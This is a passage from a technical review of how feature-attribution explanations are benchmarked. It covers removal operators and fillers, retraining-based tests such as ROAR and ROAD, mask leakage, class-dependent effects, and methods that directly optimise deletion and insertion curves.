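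To build the lowest removal curve, the greedy rule picks the word whose absence has the lowest score. With perturbation-based terms, this would be the word whose removal gives the lowest model output, and the benchmark reports the average of those outputs as the area. A good curve would then show how low a greedy search guided by the model can push the curve, and would be no evidence about the explanation.

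PredDiff would then be a particularly informative baseline. PredDiff and the greedy search would remove the same first word, the one whose removal lowers the output most. After that, PredDiff keeps its original scores, while the search tests every remaining word again. The difference between their rows in the review table would therefore measure only the benefit of recomputing.

Schnake and colleagues set all the weights to 1 in the word-removal experiments, but neither the main text nor the appendix specifies which kind of terms they used. Their discussion suggests that they used propagation. They call the query scores "highly effective in predicting the model's behavior" on reduced text, which would be an odd description if the scores were that behaviour. In a separate experiment on faces, they find a correlation between absence scores and the model's output on images whose eyes or mouth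 they had painted over. If the scores had come from running the model on those images, the two would have been identical.

If the terms come from propagation, the review benchmark tests whether SymbXAI can predict, from the full text alone, what BERT will do when words are missing. If they come from perturbation, the SymbXAI row is better read as an estimate of the best achievable curve, and LRP looks rather strong because it achieves about 88% of SymbXAI's improvement in one pass.

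FIxLIP falls between these cases because it learns from the model's outputs on masked inputs, but the masks are random. An image with 49 patches has about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ subsets of patches, so even two million samples cover a tiny fraction of them, and the fitted scores have to generalise to the sets on the curve. A gradient-based explanation still has a harder task, because it has to predict the effect of masking without any examples.

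### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The most direct comparison is between a joint explanation and its own single-feature version. FIxLIP's pair scores convert into single-token scores by a formula, and SymbXAI's terms convert into Shapley values. For each method, both versions use the same model runs and the same removal operator. If the joint version gives a better curve than the sorted single scores, the gain comes from keeping the interactions and searching over them. Comparing FIxLIP with Grad-ECLIP cannot isolate that gain, because both the source of the scores and their format change.

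An evaluator can measure how much the search adds by keeping the joint explanation fixed and varying the search method, for example by comparing greedy insertion, greedy removal and beam search. If the curves hardly change, the ordering is not what limits the results. Baniecki and colleagues start their greedy selection from several different tokens, which reduces the risk of a poor first choice.

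The comparison should also include a single-feature method that the evaluator reruns after each removal, with the same number of model runs as the joint method. Otherwise, the compute used can differ greatly. The first-order methods that Baniecki and colleagues compare with FIxLIP take about a second per explanation, while FIxLIP evaluates millions of combinations. A model-guided search with the same number of model runs would add a reference point for the best achievable curve, as random orders do for a poor one. Settings such as $\alpha$ and $p$ should be chosen on separate examples, so that no method is tuned on the test curves.

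An evaluator can also test explanations without a deletion order. Baniecki and colleagues drew 1,000 random masks for each input and measured the rank correlation between the similarities predicted by an explanation and those given by the model for the masked inputs. This test requires no search, and it also works for single-feature explanations, whose scores can be added up to make the predictions. The existing attribution methods had correlations of about 0.5. For each value of $p$ used to draw the masks, the version of FIxLIP fitted with that value did better than the baselines.

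The correlation depends on the masks. If an input has 64 tokens and each stays with a probability of 0.7, almost every mask keeps fewer than 57 tokens, so the test barely covers the first seven removals, where a deletion curve often falls fastest. FIxLIP fitted with $p = 0.7$ also did much better on the sparser masks drawn with $p = 0.3$ than the $p = 0.3$ version did on masks drawn with $p = 0.7$. Baniecki and colleagues therefore also drew masks with Shapley weights, which favour very small and very large sets, and found that FIxLIP fitted with those weights did well on average across the different masks.

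## Controlled tests of how features are removed

The benchmarks in the previous section compare explanations under a single removal operator. Researchers can also keep the explanations fixed and vary the values that replace removed features, how many features they remove at each step, or whether they retrain the model afterwards. If changing the replacement values changes which explanation ranks best, the original ranking depended partly on those values.

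### Two reasons why the output falls

Suppose an evaluator covers a dog's head with a grey square and the classifier's probability of "dog" drops from 0.9 to 0.3. The head may have been the main evidence. But if the training photographs contained no grey squares, the covered image is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and the classifier's output may be unreliable. The height of a deletion curve alone cannot separate these two effects.

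*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compares attribution methods such as Grad-CAM with random masks, which serve as a control. It concludes that lost information and the unnatural isolation of pixels both contribute to the fall in the deletion curve.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, evaluate the removal operator itself by removing regions in random order and averaging the probability of the originally predicted class over the curve. They call this average the R-OMS score, for "reference out-of-model-scope". A high score means that the model can still use the regions that remain. If the score is low, the probability drops sharply whichever regions are removed, which suggests that the filler is causing the drop.

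One of their comparisons uses two ResNet50 image classifiers that were trained differently. Patches of constant colour quickly lowered the confidence of the standard version. The other version was trained with elaborate image alterations and had learned to ignore uniform patches, so it kept predicting the right class even on heavily covered images. Whether a grey square acts as missing information therefore depends on the model, and a person cannot judge this by looking at the picture.

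Natural content can be a bad filler too. Patches from a random training image look normal on their own but don't match the rest of the picture, and the output fell steeply when they were used. Inpainting with a diffusion model, which generates content to match the surroundings, gave the highest R-OMS scores. The choice of filler affected the score most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the shape of the regions.

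A high R-OMS score can also result from a failed removal. If the inpainting model paints the dog's head back in, the probability of "dog" stays high.

### Eleven replacement values

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much the filler changes the ranking of attribution methods. They used eleven:

- zero, the average colour of the dataset, its median colour, the average colour of the image, and a random colour
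- noise from a uniform or a normal distribution
- the removed pixels shuffled across the whole image, or within a small area
- a scrambled version of the image's frequency spectrum, in either magnitude or phase

Deletion scores were computed for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 classifier, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the filler that replaced the deleted pixels, so a researcher could choose a filler that favours a particular method. Insertion rankings were much more stable. On a vision transformer, deletion rankings were just as unreliable, and insertion rankings were somewhat less stable than on the ResNet50.

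Part of this instability has nothing to do with unfamiliar inputs, because it appears even in a linear model. If the output is a weighted sum of the features, replacing feature $i$ with a constant $c$ lowers the output by

$$w_i\,(x_i - c),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight and $x_i$ the feature's value. Take a feature P with weight 3 and value 2, and a feature Q with weight 1 and value 4, for a total output of 10.

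| Filler $c$ | Fall when P goes | Fall when Q goes | Best to remove first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | P |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | either |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Q |

Each ranking is correct for its own filler. The rankings measure the effects of P and Q relative to different reference values, and someone has to decide which value counts as "absent".

Picard and colleagues prove that, with a filler of zero, the best deletion order for a linear model sorts the features by $w_i x_i$. Gradient × Input (the gradient times the feature's value), Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all give this order. In a second proof, they add noise between 0 and 1 to the feature's value and conclude that the best order sorts by weight, from largest to smallest, as the plain gradient does. The order does depend only on the weights, but the direction appears to be reversed. The noise averages 0.5, so it raises the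 output by $w_i/2$ on average. Adding noise to P raises the output from 10 to 11.5 on average, and adding it to Q raises the output only to 10.5, so the lowest curve starts with Q, which has the smaller weight. The broader conclusion still holds, since the best order changes with the filler.

Picard and colleagues also gave the classifier images that contained only filler. It confidently predicted some class for most fillers, so the fully deleted end of a deletion curve was not neutral.

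### Why insertion looks more stable

Insertion is stable, but most of its score comes from images unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues measured how far each damaged image lies from the training data by comparing the network's internal representation of it with that of the nearest training example. On average, 80% of the insertion score built up on out-of-distribution images, whereas 80% of the deletion score built up while the images were still fairly close to the training data.

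The difference comes from the starting points. Deletion starts with an intact photograph, and a good ordering lowers the output early, so most of the area lies under the first few steps. Insertion starts with a blank image, and the score favours the method that makes the image recognisable with the fewest pixels. Different fillers can produce the same winner, but this mostly reflects how the model handles nearly blank images.

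### Combining the two removal orders

Blücher and colleagues tested 40 setups, combining five fillers, four region counts from 25 to 5,000 and the two ResNet50 models. The fillers were the dataset's average colour, patches from a random training image, colours sampled from the image itself, a simple inpainting algorithm and diffusion inpainting. In each setup, they ranked six attribution methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet images. The 40 setups produced 17 different rankings for MoRF removal and 23 for LeRF.

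Their example with three methods shows how the results can conflict. Saliency here means the size of the plain gradient.

| Filler | MoRF ranking, best first | LeRF ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Random training image | Integrated Gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion inpainting | LRP, saliency, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, saliency |

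Switching the filler changes both rankings. Switching the filler and the removal order together brings the original ranking back.

The explanation lies in how much room each curve leaves for improvement. Let $r$ be the R-OMS score, which is also the average height of a random deletion curve. The gains over random are

$$\text{MoRF gain} = r - \text{MoRF area}, \qquad \text{LeRF gain} = \text{LeRF area} - r .$$

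With probabilities as outputs, the MoRF gain cannot exceed $r$ and the LeRF gain cannot exceed $1 - r$. If a harsh filler gives $r = 0.1$, even a perfect explanation improves on the random MoRF curve by at most 0.1, so small chance differences can decide the ranking of methods. A gentle filler, which makes $r$ large, limits the LeRF gain in the same way. In the experiments, the spread between methods rose with $r$ for MoRF (correlation 0.88) and fell with $r$ for LeRF (−0.92).

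Adding the gains cancels $r$:

$$\text{symmetric gain} = \text{LeRF area} - \text{MoRF area}.$$

This measure produced only 7 different rankings over the 40 setups, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring, low-ranked methods. Its scores also varied less across the setups. For LRP, the variance was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 under the MoRF gain and 0.0128 under the LeRF gain.

The two teams' results on insertion seem to conflict, probably because they used different fillers. An insertion curve is a LeRF curve read backwards. Insertion was the steadier measure in *Back to the Baseline*, but LeRF gave Blücher and colleagues more distinct rankings than MoRF did. In the 40 setups, the leading methods under LeRF agreed best when $r$ was low to medium, and MoRF rankings agreed best when it was high. The eleven fillers in *Back to the Baseline* are all crude, which would put them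 at the low end of $r$, where LeRF is steadier.

Picard and colleagues also tested the symmetric gain, with 10 fillers and 12 attribution methods, and found its ranking as unstable as those of deletion and insertion. They suggest that the earlier experiments lacked fillers that remove a lot of information. This explanation is only partly convincing, because those experiments included patches from random training images, which made the output fall steeply. A longer list of methods also contains more near-ties, which swap places easily. Although $r$ cancels from the formula, the two areas still depend on the filler, so the ranking may not be stable.

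The symmetric gain also misses much of what a joint explanation adds. It equals the gap between the insertion and deletion areas, and when features interact only in pairs, sorting them by Shapley values already maximises that gap. In the A, B, C model, the sums behind the two areas differ by 25 − 9 = 16 for the Shapley order and by 20 − 6 = 14 for the best deletion order. A joint explanation can therefore score higher than its own Shapley values only when three or more features interact.

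Blücher and colleagues also used the symmetric gain to measure how much an explanation benefits from using the same filler as the test. Shapley values can do this because they are computed by removing features. In a test with simple inpainting, Shapley values computed with the same inpainting scored 0.47. Those computed with the worst-matching filler, the average colour, scored 0.40, and LRP scored 0.35. Matching the filler raised the score, but Shapley values ranked above LRP even without it.

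*From Flexibility to Manipulation* treats the freedom to choose evaluation settings as a security problem. It shows that seemingly innocent changes to these settings can greatly alter the results for several explanation methods, and proposes ranking methods across many settings instead of one.

### Fillers that depend on the image

Picard and colleagues do not yet trust realistic inpainting as a way to remove features, although the high R-OMS scores of diffusion models support it. They want a filler that removes information and also keeps the image close to the training data. Among their static fillers, those that removed information better also pushed images further from the training data.

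Their objection to inpainting uses the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful explanation ranks the snow first, so the evaluator removes the snow. The inpainting model then uses the surroundings to fill the gap with snow, so the output hardly changes and the faithful explanation gets a bad score. If the evaluator removes the dog, the inpainting model may fill the space with more snow. The test would work properly only for a classifier that ignored the background, and the evaluator is trying to find out whether it does.

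In a second example, one attribution method picks scattered pixels and another picks a more structured region. The diffusion model reconstructs the same content from both damaged images, so the two methods get identical deletion scores. The score depends on the inpainting model as well as the classifier, and the evaluator cannot easily separate their effects.

Picard and colleagues propose a filler that depends on the model instead of the image. They optimise an image until the input to the network's last layer is zero, so that only the layer's constant terms determine the output. This filler balanced removing information and staying close to the training data better than the static fillers. However, every model needs its own filler, and the optimisation may not find the best image. They leave open the possibility that better image-dependent fillers could become reliable.

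### When the shape of the gap reveals the class

Retraining is a more direct way to deal with unfamiliar inputs. Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR ("Remove and Retrain") in 2019. The evaluator removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new classifier on the damaged images and measures its accuracy. Because the new classifier was trained on images containing the fillers, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information.

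Rong and colleagues show that this reasoning has a gap, because the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, and the evaluator paints it grey, but the new classifier can still tell the side from the position of the grey patch. Its accuracy stays high, so the good explanation gets a bad score under MoRF.

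Let $C$ be the class, $x'$ the damaged image and $M$ the mask of removed pixels. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Then

$$I(C; x') = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The term $I(C; x' \mid M)$ is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is supposed to measure. The term $I(C; M)$ is the information in the mask, and the last term corrects for it. If the mask can be recovered from the damaged image, as it can with a fixed fill colour, the correction is zero and the information in the mask counts in full.

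The leak was large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using only the masks and no pixel values. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, against about 85% for a network trained on the full images. The same version ranked last under MoRF and first under LeRF when the filler was a fixed colour. Leakage would produce this pattern because it keeps accuracy high in both orders, which counts against a method under MoRF and in its favour under LeRF.

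Retraining also changes what the test measures. If reviews contain both "great" and "superb", a model retrained without "great" can learn to rely on "superb". Accuracy would then barely fall, even if the original model depended entirely on "great".

ROAD ("Remove and Debias") is designed to make removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Adjacent missing pixels depend on one another, so the method solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot detect the exact averages. A network trained to spot filled pixels found them almost perfectly when they were filled with a fixed colour, and much less often when they were filled by ROAD.

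Rong and colleagues then ranked eight attribution methods under each procedure. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD skips retraining because it hardly changes the rankings once the removed pixels are filled in. Evaluating one explanation method took 33 seconds with ROAD, about 0.9% of the 3,903 seconds ROAR took. The difference matters on larger datasets, since checking the results on Food-101, a collection of high-resolution food photographs, required training more than 1,000 models.

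Agreement between tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because several tests can share a bias. Tests can also disagree without being faulty. In the A, B, C model, the best orders for insertion and deletion differ even with perfect information, and Rong and colleagues note that a method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. A correlation of 0.61 between MoRF and LeRF therefore does not clearly show that the test is still faulty.

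Some researchers now combine several kinds of test. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses removal tests, retraining-based and leakage-aware tests, and localisation tests that do not alter the input.

### How much to remove at each step

The size of the removed regions changes the results even with the same filler. Blücher and colleagues found that simple fillers such as a constant colour were more reliable with a few large regions than with many small ones. Inpainting was more reliable with many small regions, because a small patch is easier to guess from its surroundings than a large one. ROAD's averaging may also be less reliable with large regions, since it too fills gaps from their edges.

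On very large images, a deletion curve with an ordinary step size can miss the part where the relevant pixels are removed. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) explains classifiers of microscope slides with up to 5.5 billion pixels, on which the relevant evidence may cover less than 0.01% of the image. A common deletion curve removes 1% of the pixels per step, which is about 671,000 pixels in an 8,192 × 8,192 image. The largest targets in the paper's synthetic images measure 256 × 256 pixels, so one step could remove ten of them.

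With large enough steps, a method that ranks the target first and one that ranks it behind half a million irrelevant pixels would both remove all the evidence in the first step and get the same curve. Danese and colleagues therefore use logarithmic steps, which start small and grow. On whole slides, they plot curves from 0.1% to 10% of tissue patches removed. They also report whether explanations highlight annotated tumours or defects, because deletion may still produce images unfamiliar to the model.

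Some tests for language models keep each word at random, with a probability equal to its attribution score, to avoid the abrupt damage of deleting words in order. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with higher average scores then keeps more words, so methods are compared on different amounts of text. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients kept 18. On the sufficiency version of the test, which rewards keeping the prediction intact, random scores got 0.132 and Integrated Gradients 0.089. Every existing method tested scored below random. Only Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan introduce, scored higher, with 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

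To correct this, they raise all of a method's scores to a common power that makes the average equal a target $\pi$. Squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for example, lowers the average from 0.50 to 0.36 and preserves the order. The test then keeps the same expected number of words for every method, and the evaluator repeats it for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95.

After this correction, the attribution methods beat random scores only at values of $\pi$ above 0.5. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the models need a lot of context for these tasks or the methods rank the top words badly. The corrected test still sets word representations to zero, which never happens with natural text. The comprehensiveness version divides the change in the model's prediction by the change caused by an empty input. For one of the two models, the average ratio on one question-answering dataset was between 1.6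 and 2.4 for every method. On average, removing part of the input changed the prediction more than removing all of it, which is hard to explain if removal only takes information away.

Removing words also makes the model redistribute its attention among the remaining words. Huang and Chan therefore define a variant that freezes the attention pattern from the original input, so that the output changes mainly because the content of the removed words is missing.

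### Classes that barely react

An average over a whole dataset can hide that the test works for only some classes. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) studied classifiers of time series, in which each feature is the value at one point in time. The study used four datasets, two network architectures, five attribution methods and a range of fillers. Its score is the average gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves over the first half of the removals, which is the symmetric gain for a shortened curve.

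On the two-class dataset FordB, Baer and colleagues found that removing features changed the classifier's predictions for examples of class 1 but hardly changed them for class 0, whichever filler they used. They suspect that a classifier can associate a filler with one of the classes. If the classifier already treats a flat signal as class 0, flattening an example of class 0 cannot lower the probability of that class, however good the explanation is.

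They subtract a penalty for uneven results. With two classes, the adjusted score is

$$\overline{\mathrm{DS}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1 - \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0\right| ,$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{DS}}$ is the average gap over all examples and $\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0$ and $\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1$ are the averages within each class. If both classes have the same number of examples, this is simply the score of the worse class. The table shows results for one network, InceptionTime, and one attribution method, which scores features by occluding them.

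| Dataset | Filler | Average gap | Class-adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA (2 classes) | zero | 0.205 | −0.001 |
| FordB (2 classes) | Gaussian noise | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Wafer (2 classes) | zero | 0.278 | 0.016 |
| ElectricDevices (7 classes) | local average | 0.290 | 0.229 |

On FordA, the average of 0.205 comes from one class with a gap of about 0.41 and another with a gap of about zero. A test set with more examples of the class with the larger gap would make the same explanation look better. The effect seems smaller with seven classes, but the penalty may understate it because it averages over all pairs of classes.

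Tests with constant fillers between −2 and 2 gave further evidence that a filler's effect depends on the class. A value of 0.5 often worked best on FordA and FordB, and negative values mostly gave negative adjusted scores. Image tests could have the same problem, since *Back to the Baseline* found that a classifier confidently assigns a class to most blank images.

### Removing nodes from a graph

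Deleting a node needs no filler, but it also affects the nodes next to it, because the network's calculation often uses a node's degree, which is the number of neighbours it has. Suppose a node averages the values of three neighbours, 6, 3 and 0, and gets 3. If an evaluator deletes the neighbour with the value 0, the average rises to 4.5 because the degree falls from 3 to 2, even though the deleted node contributed nothing to the sum. A network that adds the neighbours' values instead would get 9 before and after the deletion.

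Deleting a node also changes connectivity and can cut a molecule in two. The output can therefore fall because the node's features are gone, because its neighbors' degrees have changed, or because paths through it are broken. An evaluator can separate the effect of the features from that of the structure by blanking the node's features and keeping its edges, but this brings back the problem of choosing a filler.

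Changed degrees also create a mismatch with GNN-LRP's subset scores, which are computed on the full graph with the original degrees. If the network averages over neighbours, its output on the reduced graph can differ from the subset score even if the walk scores describe the original prediction well.

Rezaei and colleagues extended retraining to graphs in *On the Discrepancies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* (2024). They retrained networks on the edges that an explanation marked as important or unimportant, for four attribution methods and five datasets. The results varied with the dataset and the network, and GNNExplainer did about as well as assigning importance to edges arbitrarily. They concluded that retraining is not a general benchmark and recommended it only for a specific network, dataset and number of retained edges.

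OAR, which Fang and colleagues proposed in 2023, tests robustness instead of removal. It keeps the subgraph that an explanation marks as important, randomly alters the rest of the graph and checks whether the prediction holds. If the subgraph determines the prediction, changes elsewhere should have little effect. Because the altered graphs can also look unlike the original data, OAR gives less weight to those that do. It covers only part of what a deletion curve measures, because it checks whether the subgraph is sufficient for the prediction but not how the prediction changes when the subgraph is removed.

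### Removing interacting features together

A joint attribution is a reason to remove features in groups, which helps when features are redundant. Danese and colleagues warn that their own search, which tests large regions one at a time and then subdivides those that matter, can miss evidence that is redundant or that depends on distant regions. In the earlier model with redundant features D and E, such a search would discard both, but removing them together would show that they matter.

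The results on region size suggest that removing neighbouring pixels as one large group reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs when the filler is a constant colour and worsens it when the filler is inpainted. The regions in these experiments varied in size but were not chosen for how their pixels interact, so the results provide little evidence about groups of scattered pixels.

Groups can make leakage worse if they follow the outlines of objects. Blücher and colleagues compared square regions with regions from the segmentation model SAM. With the simple fillers, the outputs stayed higher for SAM's regions, which they connect to information in the shape of the mask. For example, a grey patch in the shape of a dog still suggests a dog. Inpainting became less reliable with SAM's regions because it had trouble fitting whole objects into their surroundings.

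Groups also differ in size, which raises the same problem Huang and Chan found with words. Removing ten pixels as one group takes out more of the image than removing one pixel, so a fair curve has to be based on the number of features removed, not the number of groups.

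## Experiments that optimise the curve itself

If a good explanation is one with a low deletion curve and a high insertion curve, a researcher could skip the attribution method and search for the feature order that gives the best curves. Zhou and Shah call a metric solvable when such a search is possible. The areas under the deletion and insertion curves qualify because computing them takes only the input, the feature order and the model's outputs.

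Two simpler metrics have an exact solution, occlusion, which scores each word by the loss from removing it alone. The first metric checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted class, and the second is the rank correlation between the words' scores and those same losses. No explainer can beat occlusion on either metric, so anyone who took one of them as the definition of quality would have no reason to use another explainer. Zhou and Shah ask whether comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the text versions of the deletion and insertion curves, also have an exact solution.

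### Searching for the best order of words

Their test case was RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative. The table compares the orders that their beam search (width 100) found with other explanations. Higher is better for comprehensiveness and the difference, and lower is better for sufficiency.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
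|---|---|---|---|
| Searched order | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| Shapley values | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The searched order had the best value in every column, and even the faster greedy version, with its difference of 0.697, beat LIME.

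On a scale where random scores are 0% and the order found by beam search is 100%, LIME reaches 90%, Shapley values 80% and the gradient 30%. These percentages may be slightly too high, because beam search can miss the true optimum.

### Whether the searched order overfits

A search selects deletion orders only by how good their curves are. The classifier may behave erratically on the fragments left after words are deleted, so a word could rank high because removing it from one particular fragment happens to flip the output. LIME and Shapley values average a word's effect over many fragments, so a single accident of this kind affects them less.

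Zhou and Shah first scored the orders on metrics that the search had not optimised, with mixed results. Changing the predicted class required removing 25.2% of the words in the searched order, against 28.1% in LIME's. Removing only the top word changed the class in 25.0% of sentences, against 25.5% for LIME. The correlation with single-word losses was 0.438 for the searched order and 0.527 for LIME. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations differently.

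Random scores did best on a fourth metric, which checks whether the output rises steadily as the evaluator adds words from least to most important. A good explanation ranks words that lower the output last, so the evaluator adds them first and the output falls before it rises. A random order gives a steadier rise. Zhou and Shah concluded that this metric is flawed.

They then added random noise to the ranks. If the searched order depended on quirks of particular fragments, its scores should drop sharply once words swapped places. Its comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than that of the other explanations but was still the best at the highest noise level. This shows that the order is not fragile, but its scores could still reflect effects of broken text, since every noisy order also produces fragments.

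Another check compared the scores with human ratings of how positive or negative each word is. The searched order had the second-highest correlation, after LIME. This is evidence of plausibility, but it is evidence of faithfulness only if the classifier relies on the same words people do.

The planted-word tests come closer to having a known correct answer. Zhou and Shah gave the sentences random labels, so that the original words carried no information, then planted a clue to the label and trained a new model. The clue was a word such as "terrible" or "excellent", an added sentence, or a change to common words, such as turning every article into "a" for one class and "the" for the other. In some versions both classes received clues, and in others only one did. The table gives the precision, which is the share of a text's $n$ clue words that appear among its $n$ top-ranked words.

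| Clue | Classes with a clue | Searched order | LIME | Shapley values | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added word | both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Added word | one | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Added sentence | both | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Added sentence | one | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Changed words | both | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Changed words | one | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

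The searched order had one clear win, when only one class had an added sentence. Removing that sentence turns the text into an ordinary example of the other class, so the deletion curve falls when the clue is removed. If both classes have an added sentence, removing it leaves a text that belongs to neither, and the model's output on it means little. Even when only one class had the sentence, the searched order placed the lowest-ranked clue word further down on average (38% of the way) than LIME (32%) or the gradient (30%).

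An explainer cannot solve a planted-word test by searching, because only the evaluator knows which words are the clues. But these tests only cover clues that a researcher can plant.

### Searching with a fixed budget

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) had already found, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, that direct search outperforms attribution methods. They gave each method about 1,000 passes through a BERT classifier per explanation. They looked for a separate set of words at each of four sizes rather than a single order, so the sets did not have to be nested.

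Parallel Local Search, the best method tested, makes ten parallel runs, each starting from a random set of features. Each run repeatedly tries a similar set and keeps the change if the score improves. Random search, the simplest alternative, draws sets at random and keeps the best one. Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat it. On comprehensiveness for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, Parallel Local Search scored 72.8 points, against 55.8 for random search and 52.0 for LIME (100 points is a probability of 1).

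Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, which covered five datasets and two ways of training the classifier. This shows how much a method gains by checking the metric itself, even when it only picks the best of many guesses, but it gives little evidence about whether random sets are good explanations.

Hase and colleagues also give an unusual account of why unfamiliar inputs are a problem. They are concerned with where the model's reaction to the damaged input comes from. They reject the usual complaint that an evaluator cannot tell whether the output changed because information was lost or because the input was strange. For a fixed model, they argue, there is no ambiguity, since the output changed because the features changed.

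Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explains a prediction by comparing the output on the word with the output when the mask symbol replaces it. The mask never occurred in the training data, so the model's output on it depends largely on its random starting weights and the designer's settings. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. Hase and colleagues call an explanation that breaks this expectation "socially misaligned" and apply the same argument to the metrics.

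Hase and colleagues' remedy is to add a copy of each training example with most of its words masked. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised it on damaged inputs by up to 22.9 points. It also made the metrics harder to optimise. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness that random search reached fell from 55.8 to 31.6. They infer that unfamiliar inputs make it easy to find sets that push the output to 0 or 1.

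That inference is plausible, but retraining also changes the model. Training on texts that keep as little as 5% of their words teaches a classifier to predict from whatever words remain, so removing the most important words should hurt its predictions less. Both effects would lower comprehensiveness, and the experiment can't separate them.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea by masking anywhere from none to all of the words in half of each training batch. They tested statistically whether the masked inputs were still in-distribution for the model, and recomputed the importance scores after each round of masking. Across 16 datasets, scores that rely on masking became consistently more faithful. Zhou and Shah had set aside the problem of out-of-distribution inputs. Madsen and colleagues argue that beam search on such a model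 addresses it, and that the model becomes "indirectly inherently explainable". The approach requires control over training, so it can't help someone explain an existing model.

### Networks trained on the curve

Møller and colleagues use a network, Ra-NEM, to predict an order instead of searching for one. They believed that nobody had optimised the curves directly before, but Zhou and Shah had done so for text in 2022.

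Ra-NEM was trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested on 1,000 others, for four image classifiers. The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve.

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| IBA | 0.531 | 0.311 | 0.522 | not run | 0.455 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 | 0.423 |
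| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |

IBA, which limits how much information can pass through the network, has the second-best average, but that average covers only three classifiers. On those three, Ra-NEM averages 0.490. NEMt, an earlier trained explainer, marks a set of important pixels without ranking them.

On ConvNeXt and ViT, Ra-NEM has a large lead over methods that search each image separately, such as RISE. Its lead over RISE on ResNet50 is less secure. Five further training runs gave Ra-NEM scores between 0.581 and 0.602, all below the 0.607 in the table. On VGG16 it came fifth, behind RISE, IBA, Grad-CAM++ and Smooth Pixel Mask. Møller and colleagues suspect that this is because Ra-NEM never checks the order against the image being explained.

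That weakness makes the score better evidence, because Ra-NEM has not seen the model's outputs on damaged versions of the test image. A good curve therefore means it learned something general about which regions the model needs, though it can still learn general weaknesses of the model. Ra-NEM also did well on measures outside its training objective. ResNet50's prediction changed after 16.8% of the image was removed in Ra-NEM's order, compared with 24.2% in RISE's. Ra-NEM's maps were the least sensitive to small changes in the input, and they changed when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, as an explanation of that classifier should.

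In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained AHA, a similar network for vision transformers. Like Ra-NEM, it learns through a smooth approximation of the ranking step. They warn that optimising individual pixels could exploit fine-grained artifacts that target weaknesses of the particular architecture. To reduce this risk, they rank square regions instead of pixels during training, randomly vary the size and position of the grid, and penalise isolated peaks.

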